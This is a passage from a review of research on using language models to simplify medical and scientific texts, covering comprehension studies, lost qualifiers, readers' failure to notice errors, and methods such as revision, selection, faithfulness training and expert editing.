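| Biomedical papers | +14.6 | Yes |
| Finance | +5.5 | Yes |
| Aerospace and computer science | +3.8 | No |
| Law | +3.5 | Yes |
| Biology, and literature and philosophy | About −2 on average (calculated) | Yes, in both |

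The researchers report gains in only four subjects. The last row shows the average change in the other two that would make the overall gain 3.9 points. A drop of two points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that simplification helped readers answer questions on these subjects, and it did make them more confident. The researchers conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

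The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the study could detect small changes in confidence more easily than small changes in accuracy. The narrow interval for the confidence ratings (0.21 to 0.27) suggests that the analysis treated every answer as independent, although each person gave between eight and 14 answers. The researchers call the accuracy gains in law, finance and aerospace significant, but they give an interval only for biomedical papers, of about six points in either direction. The other subjects had similar numbers of readers, so the interval for law probably includes zero.

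The biomedical gain is much more convincing, though nearly two thirds of it came from three of the ten questions. The largest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The correct answer included the word "scarring", which also appeared in the simplified text, while the original used only "fibrosis". Much of the gain may therefore have come from explaining hard words, which is useful but narrower than helping readers understand a study.

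### Whether two questions can reveal a lost qualifier

A multiple-choice question can reveal a lost qualifier only if the question is about that qualifier. Google's questions were mostly about main ideas, and the published texts include changes that neither question would have detected.

| Source | Simplified version | What the two questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| CAR T-cell therapy, a cancer treatment, has a "9% overall response rate" in solid tumors. | It has "only a 9% success rate overall". | Why the therapy is hard to use, and what a different treatment needs in order to work |
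| A lung disease is "increasingly recognized". | It is "becoming more common". | What happens to the lungs, and how the disease affects their size and function |
| A US tax rule excludes most people who were a "nonresident alien" during the year. | The term means "someone not a US citizen living in the US". | Why someone might itemize deductions, and what might limit the standard deduction |

The first change is an overgeneralization. CAR T-cell therapy works far better against some blood cancers, so a leukaemia patient could answer both questions correctly and still be badly misled about the treatment. In the second, doctors may just be diagnosing the disease more often. The same text produced the 38-point improvement, so a simplification can help readers a great deal on one point and still misinform them on another.

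The third is an added explanation that most readers would take to mean a foreigner who lives in the United States. Many such people count as residents for tax purposes and could wrongly conclude that they can't take the standard deduction.

If a text makes ten claims and two questions each test a different one at random, any particular claim has a 20% chance of being tested. The chance is lower for qualifiers when the questions focus on main ideas. Even when a question reveals an error, it has little effect on an average over 62 questions. Readers did worse on some of Google's questions after simplification, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or distortion.

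A better question would include the overgeneralization as an answer choice. For the invented pain trial, the question could be "Does the drug help people without diabetes?", with the options "yes", "no" and "the trial did not test this". Readers who saw only "The drug reduces pain" would probably choose "yes".

### Questions designed to find lost meaning

Agrawal and Carpuat designed their test to measure whether simplification preserves meaning, not whether it helps people who find the original hard. They recruited 112 native English speakers, assuming that if such readers did worse with one version of a text, that version was probably the cause. The test used 60 passages from news articles, with three questions each. Participants read the original, a human editor's simplification, or the output of one of nine systems, and one person answered each question for each version.

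Every question had one correct answer and three wrong ones, including a plausible misreading of the relevant passage. The researchers added a fifth option for questions that the passage did not give enough information to answer. The table shows results for five of the 11 versions.

| Version | Correct | Plausible misreading | Other wrong answer | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
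| Human editor | 77.2% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| MUSS (best system) | 76.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 9.4% | 1.1% | 15.0% |
| Keep It Simple (worst system) | 20.5% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 64.4% |

The test clearly identified the worst system, which deleted and invented so much that readers could answer only a fifth of the questions, but it could not distinguish between the better ones. Readers of ChatGPT's simplifications got seven fewer questions right out of 180 than readers of the originals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

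Readers marked 14% of questions as unanswerable with the best system's simplifications, but they also marked 12% as unanswerable with the original articles, which contained all the answers. Agrawal and Carpuat found that these questions required complex inferences, and that readers became cautious when they could call a question unanswerable. A fairer measure uses only the questions that people could answer from both the original and the human editor's version. Readers still marked at least 8% of these as unanswerable with every system. Some of that is disagreement between readers, since two people answering the same questions agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44).

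Even these questions could miss an overgeneralization. In one article, a robotics expert explains that an "off-the-shelf" drone will crash if it loses radio contact. The simplified passage drops "off-the-shelf", so the claim covers every drone. The question is about "a typical drone", and the correct answer is the same for both versions.

### Summaries by models and by people

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, compared GPT-4's summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts with existing lay summaries by human experts. GPT-4 summarised each abstract six times, with prompts that emphasised simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness, all four or none. The 150 participants, recruited online, had no medical training. For each summary, they answered three multiple-choice questions on the summarised study's motivation, methods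 and results, and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

Readers rated no GPT-4 version significantly higher than the human-written summaries on any quality, and only one significantly lower, on background information. But they answered significantly more questions correctly with the human-written summaries. GPT-4's summaries also scored as easier to read on readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, so neither the formulas nor the ratings showed that people understood these summaries less well. The paper shows the size of the difference in comprehension only in a chart.

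Participants also wrote down what they remembered. (The paper's discussion credits the human-written summaries with better recall as well, but its results show no significant difference.)

The researchers don't know why people understood the human-written summaries better. These were the shortest, which may have made answers easier to find. The questions may also have favoured them. Llama 3 wrote the questions, and the paper does not specify which text it worked from. If it used the human-written summaries, GPT-4 would have lost points for leaving out details that only the human writers had included.

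The data were also noisy. Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed the researchers' checks on attention and completion time, but the main comparison used all 1,346. Careless answers would normally hide a difference rather than create one, and the researchers report similar patterns in the 459 responses that passed.

In this study, when a reader's rating was one standard deviation higher, the share of correct answers was about four to five percentage points higher. The link was strongest for perceived faithfulness and weakest for simplicity. Among ten automatic metrics, only QAEval, which uses questions and answers, significantly predicted comprehension in the 459 more reliable responses. SARI did not, although Agrawal and Carpuat found that it ranked their nine systems much as readers' scores did (a correlation of 0.73). These results are compatible because a metric can rank systems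 well and still fail on individual texts.

#### A trial with breast cancer patients

Later comparisons have found better results for the models. In the 2025 trial with 453 readers, people understood ChatGPT-assisted Cochrane summaries, which editors had corrected, as well as human-written ones. A Croatian trial, published in October 2026, tested summaries on patients for whom the topic mattered. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it enrolled 133 people at the University Hospital of Split who had breast cancer that had not spread to distant organs. Each read two summaries in Croatian, one on exercise during treatment and one on psychological support. The researchers randomly assigned 67 patients to the original Cochrane summaries and 66 to versions by ChatGPT-4o.

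The main outcome was how strongly patients intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trial also measured comprehension, trust, clarity and confidence in the decision. It found no significant overall difference on any of them.

A trial of this size could miss a real difference, so the researchers added equivalence tests. These require a margin, Δ, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is above −Δ and below Δ. At the usual 5% level, the summaries count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those limits:

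−Δ < lower limit and upper limit < Δ

If the margin is ten points, an interval from −4 to 7 would show equivalence, while one from −4 to 13 would show neither equivalence nor a difference. In the Croatian trial, the tests supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence in the decision.

This is better evidence than a lack of significance alone, but the tests were not part of the original plan, and a margin is more convincing when researchers fix it in advance. The effect of the ChatGPT version on comprehension, intention and confidence also depended on the topic, and in the overall averages a gain on one topic can cancel out a loss on the other. The trial covered only two topics, so it can't show how ChatGPT would do on others. The tests also don't show that the summaries were equally accurate, because patients can understand an inaccurate summary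 just as well as an accurate one.

#### A newer model with a chatbot

In *ReLay*, 50 readers averaged 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension when they questioned a GPT-5.2 chatbot before reading a tailored summary, and 9.03 when they read expert-written Cochrane summaries, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven readers scored higher with the chatbot and tailored summary, and 13 scored lower.

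The gain may not come from the summaries themselves. Participants had already discussed each review with the chatbot for several turns. The tailored summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398 for the expert-written ones. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice could have helped.

Participants rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities in the survey, including faithfulness (4.28 compared with 4.05). But unlike in the study by Guo and colleagues, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well participants understood the summaries. This weak correlation is also a problem for the Munich trial of simplified CT reports, because its patients rated their own comprehension.

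### Whether readers notice errors

The most direct evidence on whether lay readers notice errors is a small experiment in *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes in plain language and chose summaries with real errors. According to one summary, the doctor had ordered more tests for a patient's blood pressure, but the note described it as stable and called for no change. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions that required noticing such conflicts.

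Every participant had the original note beside the summary. For half of the questions, they could also point at a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note. The last two rows come from a second set of questions, about summaries that doctors had checked.

| Summary | Links to the note | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | No | 12.5% |
| With errors | Yes | 70% |
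| Checked by doctors | No | 75% |
| Checked by doctors | Yes | 90% |

Without the links, readers of the faulty summaries gave five correct answers out of 40 (12.5%) and averaged 2.9 minutes per question, compared with 1.8 minutes with the links. They did far better on the checked summaries, so difficulty with medical notes in general doesn't explain the result. But the questions about errors were deliberately tricky, and a reader had to select every correct option to get credit, so the 12.5% doesn't measure the share of errors people would notice in ordinary reading.

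Readers were about as confident without the links as with them. Someone who has missed an error has no reason to feel unsure, so asking patients whether a text was clear won't reveal that it misled them.

Ordinary readers may be worse than these participants at noticing errors, because many never see the source. Without it, they can notice an error only if the text contradicts itself or something they already know, and a missing qualifier usually causes neither contradiction. Lay readers also tend to interpret a general statement such as "statins reduce heart attacks" more broadly than researchers do, so an overly broad claim may seem normal to them.

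Doctors checked 159 of the links, which GPT-4 had created, and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Kambhamettu and colleagues caution that a wrong link could make the note appear to support a false claim.

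## Methods that reduce errors

Readers rarely notice errors in simplified text, so someone has to prevent or correct them before publication. Asking the model to be accurate doesn't reliably prevent errors, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that it made conclusions broader. The evidence is mixed on whether a lower temperature helps. Researchers have therefore tried more elaborate methods.

| Method | Errors it mainly targets | Cost in readability | Who or what confirmed the gain |
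|---|---|---|---|
| Refining the prompt automatically | Omissions, distortions, false additions | Traded against errors in the score | Readers for comprehension, only models for errors |
| Revising against the source | Additions and contradictions | About three to five grades | Automatic scores |
| Choosing among several versions | Large omissions | Not measured | Automatic scores |
| Training for faithfulness | Unsupported statements | None apparent | Mostly automatic scores |
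| Leaving some words unsimplified | Bad replacements | More hard words remain | One person per language |
| Templates and a checking loop | Missing content, unsupported statements | 0.2 to 3.4 grades | Automatic scores |
| Expert editing | All kinds | Longer text | Experts |

### Google's prompt-refinement system

The system in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* uses several of Google's Gemini models to improve the prompt for another. Each round has six steps:

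1. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplifies 123 short texts, averaging 62 words, with the current prompt.
2. Gemini Ultra rates the readability of each result from 1 to 10.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro splits each source into single claims and matches them to passages in the simplified text. It also lists any claims in the simplified text that match nothing in the source.
4. The same model labels eight kinds of error. The program adds up their weights and divides the total by 10.
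5. The prompt's score is the average readability rating minus the average error score.
6. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrites the prompt, and the next round begins.

The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the scores had levelled off. They picked the final prompt by hand from the best ones and added four worked examples. They had set the error weights, which are used to calculate the last column below, by their own judgement of how serious each error was.

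| Group | Error | Weight | Errors that cancel one point of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information loss | Whole claim missing | 2 | 5 |
| Information loss | Specificity lost | 1 | 10 |
| Information loss | Nuance or connotation lost | 2 | 5 |
| Information gain | False addition | 4 | 2.5 |
| Information gain | Off-topic addition | 1 | 10 |
| Distortion | Claim no longer factual | 4 | 2.5 |
| Distortion | Significant loss of fidelity | 3 | 3.3 |
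| Distortion | Minor loss of fidelity | 1 | 10 |

The following is an interpretation of the published formula, not a finding of the study. Each lost nuance adds 2 / 10 = 0.2 to the error score, so five lost nuances cancel a one-point gain in readability. A prompt that made every text one point easier by removing four nuances from each would therefore score higher than before. In a text of 62 words, four nuances could be most of the qualifiers.

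If a model shortened the invented sentence about the diabetes drug to "The drug reduces pain," a judge might count the missing "may" and "slightly" as lost nuances (2 each) and the missing population, time limit and comparator as lost specificity (1 each). The total of 7 gives an error score of 0.7. If the readability judge rated this version only one point higher than a version that kept every limit, the unfaithful version would score 0.3 higher overall.

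Averaging also hides rare errors. One false addition in one of the 123 texts lowers the prompt's score by only 0.4 / 123, or about 0.003. Adding a correct and relevant definition does not lower the score, because only false and off-topic additions have weights. The formula would also penalise longer texts more, because errors can add up while the readability rating is capped at 10.

The formula describes what the search favoured, but the researchers could have rejected a high-scoring prompt that left out too much. They used people's ratings of 129 pairs of texts to improve the readability judge but describe no similar step for the error judge. They also don't report how many errors the first and last prompts produced. In the randomized study, readers answered more questions correctly with the final system's texts, which is evidence that the texts were useful but not that the 824 rounds had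 made them more accurate.

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, 2026) adds a loop of automatic checks to a system that retrieves reference material before simplifying information about diabetes. It cites earlier work in which models' texts about a respiratory condition stayed at a 12th-to-14th-grade reading level even after a request to simplify them.

### Revising against the source

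A second pass can correct a model's simplification. For the 2025 SimpleText task, the DS@GT team from Georgia Tech gave Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) a source and its simplified version. The team prompted the model to make the simplified version factually consistent with the source, remove unrelated or inaccurate information, and return the text unchanged if it needed no correction.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* reports results for two simplification systems on two sets of Cochrane texts. Each cell shows the figure before and after revision.

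| System and number of texts | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Length relative to source | Proportion of words added | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary-based, 37 | 9.6 → 12.7 | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.31 → 0.23 | 40.3 → 41.3 |
| Plan-guided, 37 | 7.8 → 12.9 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 42.3 → 37.3 |
| Summary-based, 217 | 9.9 → 12.8 | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 42.9 → 42.1 |
| Plan-guided, 217 | 7.8 → 13.0 | 0.48 → 0.96 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 43.0 → 33.4 |

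The team concludes that the revised texts were more accurate but often more complex. The claim about complexity is well supported, since revision raised the reading grade level by about three to five years of schooling. For the plan-guided system, revision also roughly doubled the length of the texts without reducing the proportion of added words. The reviser seems to have restored much of the source rather than just removing invented content.

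The evidence for greater accuracy is weaker because nobody checked the facts. The team relies mainly on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human-written versions and penalises texts that are too short. Making a short text longer can therefore raise its BLEU score without removing any errors. The prompt didn't tell the reviser to keep the language simple, so a prompt that did might reduce readability less.

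A reviser could change only the doubtful passages. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that drafts a summary of clinical notes, uses signals from inside the model to find weakly supported phrases, and rewrites only those. The system did better than ordinary prompting on automatic measures and in a human evaluation. It was tested on clinical summarization, so the results don't show how much readability this approach would preserve in lay texts.

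### Choosing among several versions

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a program can generate several simplifications and keep the best. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes a system that produces five versions of each sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and ranks them without needing a human rewrite:

score = 0.40 × words kept + 0.25 × length + 0.20 × shorter words + 0.15 × vocabulary

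"Words kept" is the share of the source's distinct words that the new version contains. "Length" is 1 if the new version is 55% to 85% as long as the source, and lower otherwise. "Shorter words" is the relative drop in average word length. "Vocabulary" is the share of words that appear on a list of 40 words common in Cochrane's plain language summaries.

The heavy weight on kept words is deliberate, since oversimplifying a medical review can be harmful. It protects well against drastic cuts. For example, "The drug reduces pain" would do badly because it is far too short and keeps only three of the 17 distinct words in the invented source sentence.

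The formula does not check facts, so when versions differ only slightly in meaning, it can give the less accurate one a higher score. If one version changes "may" to "might" and another changes it to "will", with no other differences, they tie on words kept and length in words. The version with "will" scores slightly higher because it is one letter shorter, unless the vocabulary list favours "might".

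The best entry, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, produced text with a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.2 and 73% of the source's length. It had the highest SARI score of any system that worked sentence by sentence. The paper doesn't compare the selected versions with a single attempt by the same model, so the benefit of selection is unknown, and no person rated the texts. The paper lists using a model judge to choose among versions as future work. That would address accuracy more directly, but it would add to the computation already needed to generate every sentence five times.

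### Training for faithfulness

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike prompting and revision. The model produces several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It is difficult to score long answers for faithfulness without paying people to read them.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, used 10,000 synthetic questions to teach models to answer from a given passage rather than from memory. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each. Half of the passages were deliberately false. For example, if a passage gives France as Super Mario's country of origin, the correct answer is "France", so a model that relies on memory gets it wrong.

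The model had to write its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer. It earned one point for each of the following:

- **Accuracy:** the short answer matched the passage.
- **Usefulness of the long answer:** the model could still answer the question correctly when the long answer replaced the passage.
- **Format:** the response had the required parts.

The researchers then tested the models on 11 other tasks, including simplifying 1,000 texts from Wikilarge. The faithfulness score is the share of simplifications in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement. GPT-4o rated writing quality.

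| Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 77.1% | 84.4% | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 57.8% | 86.1% | 79.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) | 82.3% | 91.1% | 83.1 | 89.7 |

These are large gains for models that had not been trained on simplification, and they brought the small models close to GPT-4o's 88.1%. Readability showed no sign of declining. However, Wikipedia sentences are easier than trial abstracts, and the checker looks only for unsupported statements, so leaving information out does not lower a model's score.

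In the source text for one of the paper's examples, an enhanced blue version of the first Pokémon games followed Red and Green and became the basis for the international release. The trained model wrote that Red and Green "were later enhanced and reprogrammed for international release". Si and colleagues mark this as a success, but it omits the blue version and makes it unclear which game the makers reprogrammed.

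The second reward was essential. When the researchers used ordinary training on the short answers, the model learned to copy fragments. For example, it reduced the Pokémon passage to "Pocket Monsters Red and Green", which is not a useful simplification.

Three PhD students compared 90 outputs from the trained and untrained Llama models, including 30 simplifications. Si and colleagues report that this comparison also found fewer unfaithful statements after training, but the result combines three tasks. The rewards would probably do little to preserve qualifiers, because facts such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan" don't contain any.

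*Right at My Level* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to simplify text, rewarding it for using vocabulary at the reader's level, preserving meaning (as measured by an entailment model), and writing coherently. The YandexGPT model that lost so much accuracy at beginner level had no reward for meaning. The vocabulary and meaning rewards can still conflict, because words missing from the reference vocabulary count as too hard. Keeping a term such as "placebo" might lower the vocabulary reward, while removing it could lower the meaning reward.

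### Leaving hard words alone

Sometimes it is safest to leave the text unchanged. Hayakawa and colleagues tested this for single words, using small models that can run on a phone or tablet. Their program adds up the log-probabilities that the model gave to each part of its suggested replacement, and keeps the original word if the total is below a threshold.

One annotator per language judged replacements for 100 words. A replacement counted as harmful if it changed the meaning, was harder than the original, broke the grammar or made no sense. The table shows results for a trained version of Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), with the threshold set so that at most 10% of all words received a harmful replacement. The last column is calculated from the others.

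| Language | Helpful, no threshold | Harmful, no threshold | Helpful, with threshold | Left unchanged, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63% | 27% | 46% | 44% |
| Spanish | 63% | 19% | 61% | 29% |
| Catalan | 38% | 49% | 34% | 56% |
| German | 38% | 51% | 16% | 74% |
| Japanese | 21% | 73% | 13% | 77% |

In Spanish, the threshold removed almost half of the harmful replacements and hardly any of the helpful ones. In German, it removed more than half of the helpful ones and left about three quarters of the hard words unchanged. One reason is that the small models often gave high confidence scores to ungrammatical words in German and Japanese.

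Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct in some models. An untrained version of Qwen replaced "editing" with "writing", which changes the meaning, and its confidence in this answer was higher than in 92% of its other answers. The trained version suggested "proofreading", also a bad replacement, but its confidence in that answer was among its lowest.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. Hayakawa and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same words on which they measured the benefit. They also automatically counted a replacement as helpful if people had suggested it, so the nonsensical "main length" would count as helpful. They haven't tested the method on whole sentences, where a program could keep the original wording and add a definition.

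### Templates and checking loops

A template can prevent omissions by requiring the model to cover particular topics. *A Multi-Agent Framework with Diagnostic Feedback for Iterative Plain Language Summary Generation* (Arias Russi, Salazar Lara and Manrique, 2025) describes a system built around Cochrane's template, which has sections for a review's background, methods, results and limitations. The system divides the work among 14 agents, which are separately prompted copies of a model. Some extract information for one section each, another assembles the draft, and others edit and evaluate it.

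In one version, the evaluator sends each draft back with comments until it approves the text, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used 100 Cochrane abstracts to compare this loop with a single long prompt containing the same guidelines. AlignScore estimates how well the abstract supports the summary.

| Model | AlignScore, single prompt | AlignScore, loop | Grade, single prompt | Grade, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
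| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.782 | 0.799 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.770 | 0.795 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.740 | 0.800 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.754 | 0.782 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.850 | 0.840 | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The loop raised AlignScore for four of the five models but made all five models' text harder to read. Arias Russi and colleagues call the overall results inconclusive and ran no significance tests. The higher scores may only mean that the text stays closer to the abstract, not that it is more accurate. Cochrane's human-written summaries scored only 0.755, probably because they include details from the full reviews.

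The evaluator can also miss errors because it checks the draft against what the extraction agents found, not against the abstract. If an agent misses the comparison group or misreads a result, the evaluator cannot detect the mistake.

Another version of the system used a glossary of 20,637 medical terms with plain alternatives from professional dictionaries, which should reduce invented definitions. With Gemini, its output scored 0.791 on AlignScore and read at a grade 8.6 level, almost as readable as the single prompt's output. But it used about 10 million tokens for 100 abstracts, and nobody checked whether the definitions fit their context.

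### Expert editing

People can correct any kind of error, including those that no metric detects. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* recommends treating a model's simplifications as drafts. In its two-stage process, readers from other fields first mark what they find difficult, and experts then use those marks to revise the text. Experts can then spend their time on the passages that cause trouble, but readers can't mark errors they don't notice.

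*Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (Han, Shi and Dai, 2026) reports the clearest recent test of expert editing. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote texts on 15 jaw disorder topics, and two specialists corrected its drafts and also wrote their own versions. Three other clinicians then rated all the texts without knowing their origin.

| Version | Accuracy and completeness (1–5) | Average sentence length in characters |
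|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.15 | 33.9 |
| Claude's draft | 3.23 | 21.1 |
| Specialists' own text | 4.48 | 27.3 |
| Claude's draft, edited by specialists | 4.49 | 20.4 |

Editing took the specialists 72% less time than writing from scratch, and the sentences stayed short, but the edited texts were 27% longer than the drafts. Practice may explain part of the time saving, because the same two specialists did both tasks. They also kept their own time logs.

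Much of the rise from 3.23 to 4.49 probably came from specialists adding information that the originals had lacked, rather than from correcting simplification errors. The rating combined accuracy with completeness, and Claude's drafts scored about the same as the originals. Starting from a draft didn't always help. On dietary advice, the edited text scored 4.2, while the specialists' own text scored 5.0.

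Editing takes much longer when the text must meet a publisher's standards. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, medical writers took an average of 165 minutes to write a plain language abstract without AI, 115 minutes with a draft from a general AI tool and 98 minutes with a draft from a tailored one. Only the time saved with the tailored tool was statistically significant.

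Checking a model's draft of a short document may save no time. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit a model's drafts or write discharge documents themselves. The 17 who finished worked on six simulated patients in early 2025. Editing saved an average of 59 seconds on summaries but added 53 seconds to referrals, which took only about three minutes to write from scratch. Neither difference was statistically significant. The edited documents scored best in most areas of quality, and the unedited drafts scored worst overall. These documents were for other doctors, but checking a simplified version of a short scan report could also take as long as writing one.

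Few studies directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%, close to the 90% in the earlier example of a large hospital. The paper also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, compared with three minutes per report in the hospital example.

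Reviewers of simplified text might do worse than 88%, because speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in context, while an overgeneralized conclusion usually reads well. Omissions are even harder to catch, as *For the record* notes, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Linking simplified phrases to the source helped readers in the *Traceable Text* experiment, but it doesn't expose omissions, since a missing fact has no phrase to link. Reviewers may get more help from a list of source facts that seem to be missing from the simplified text, like the one Lin and colleagues' tool produces for summaries of patient records.
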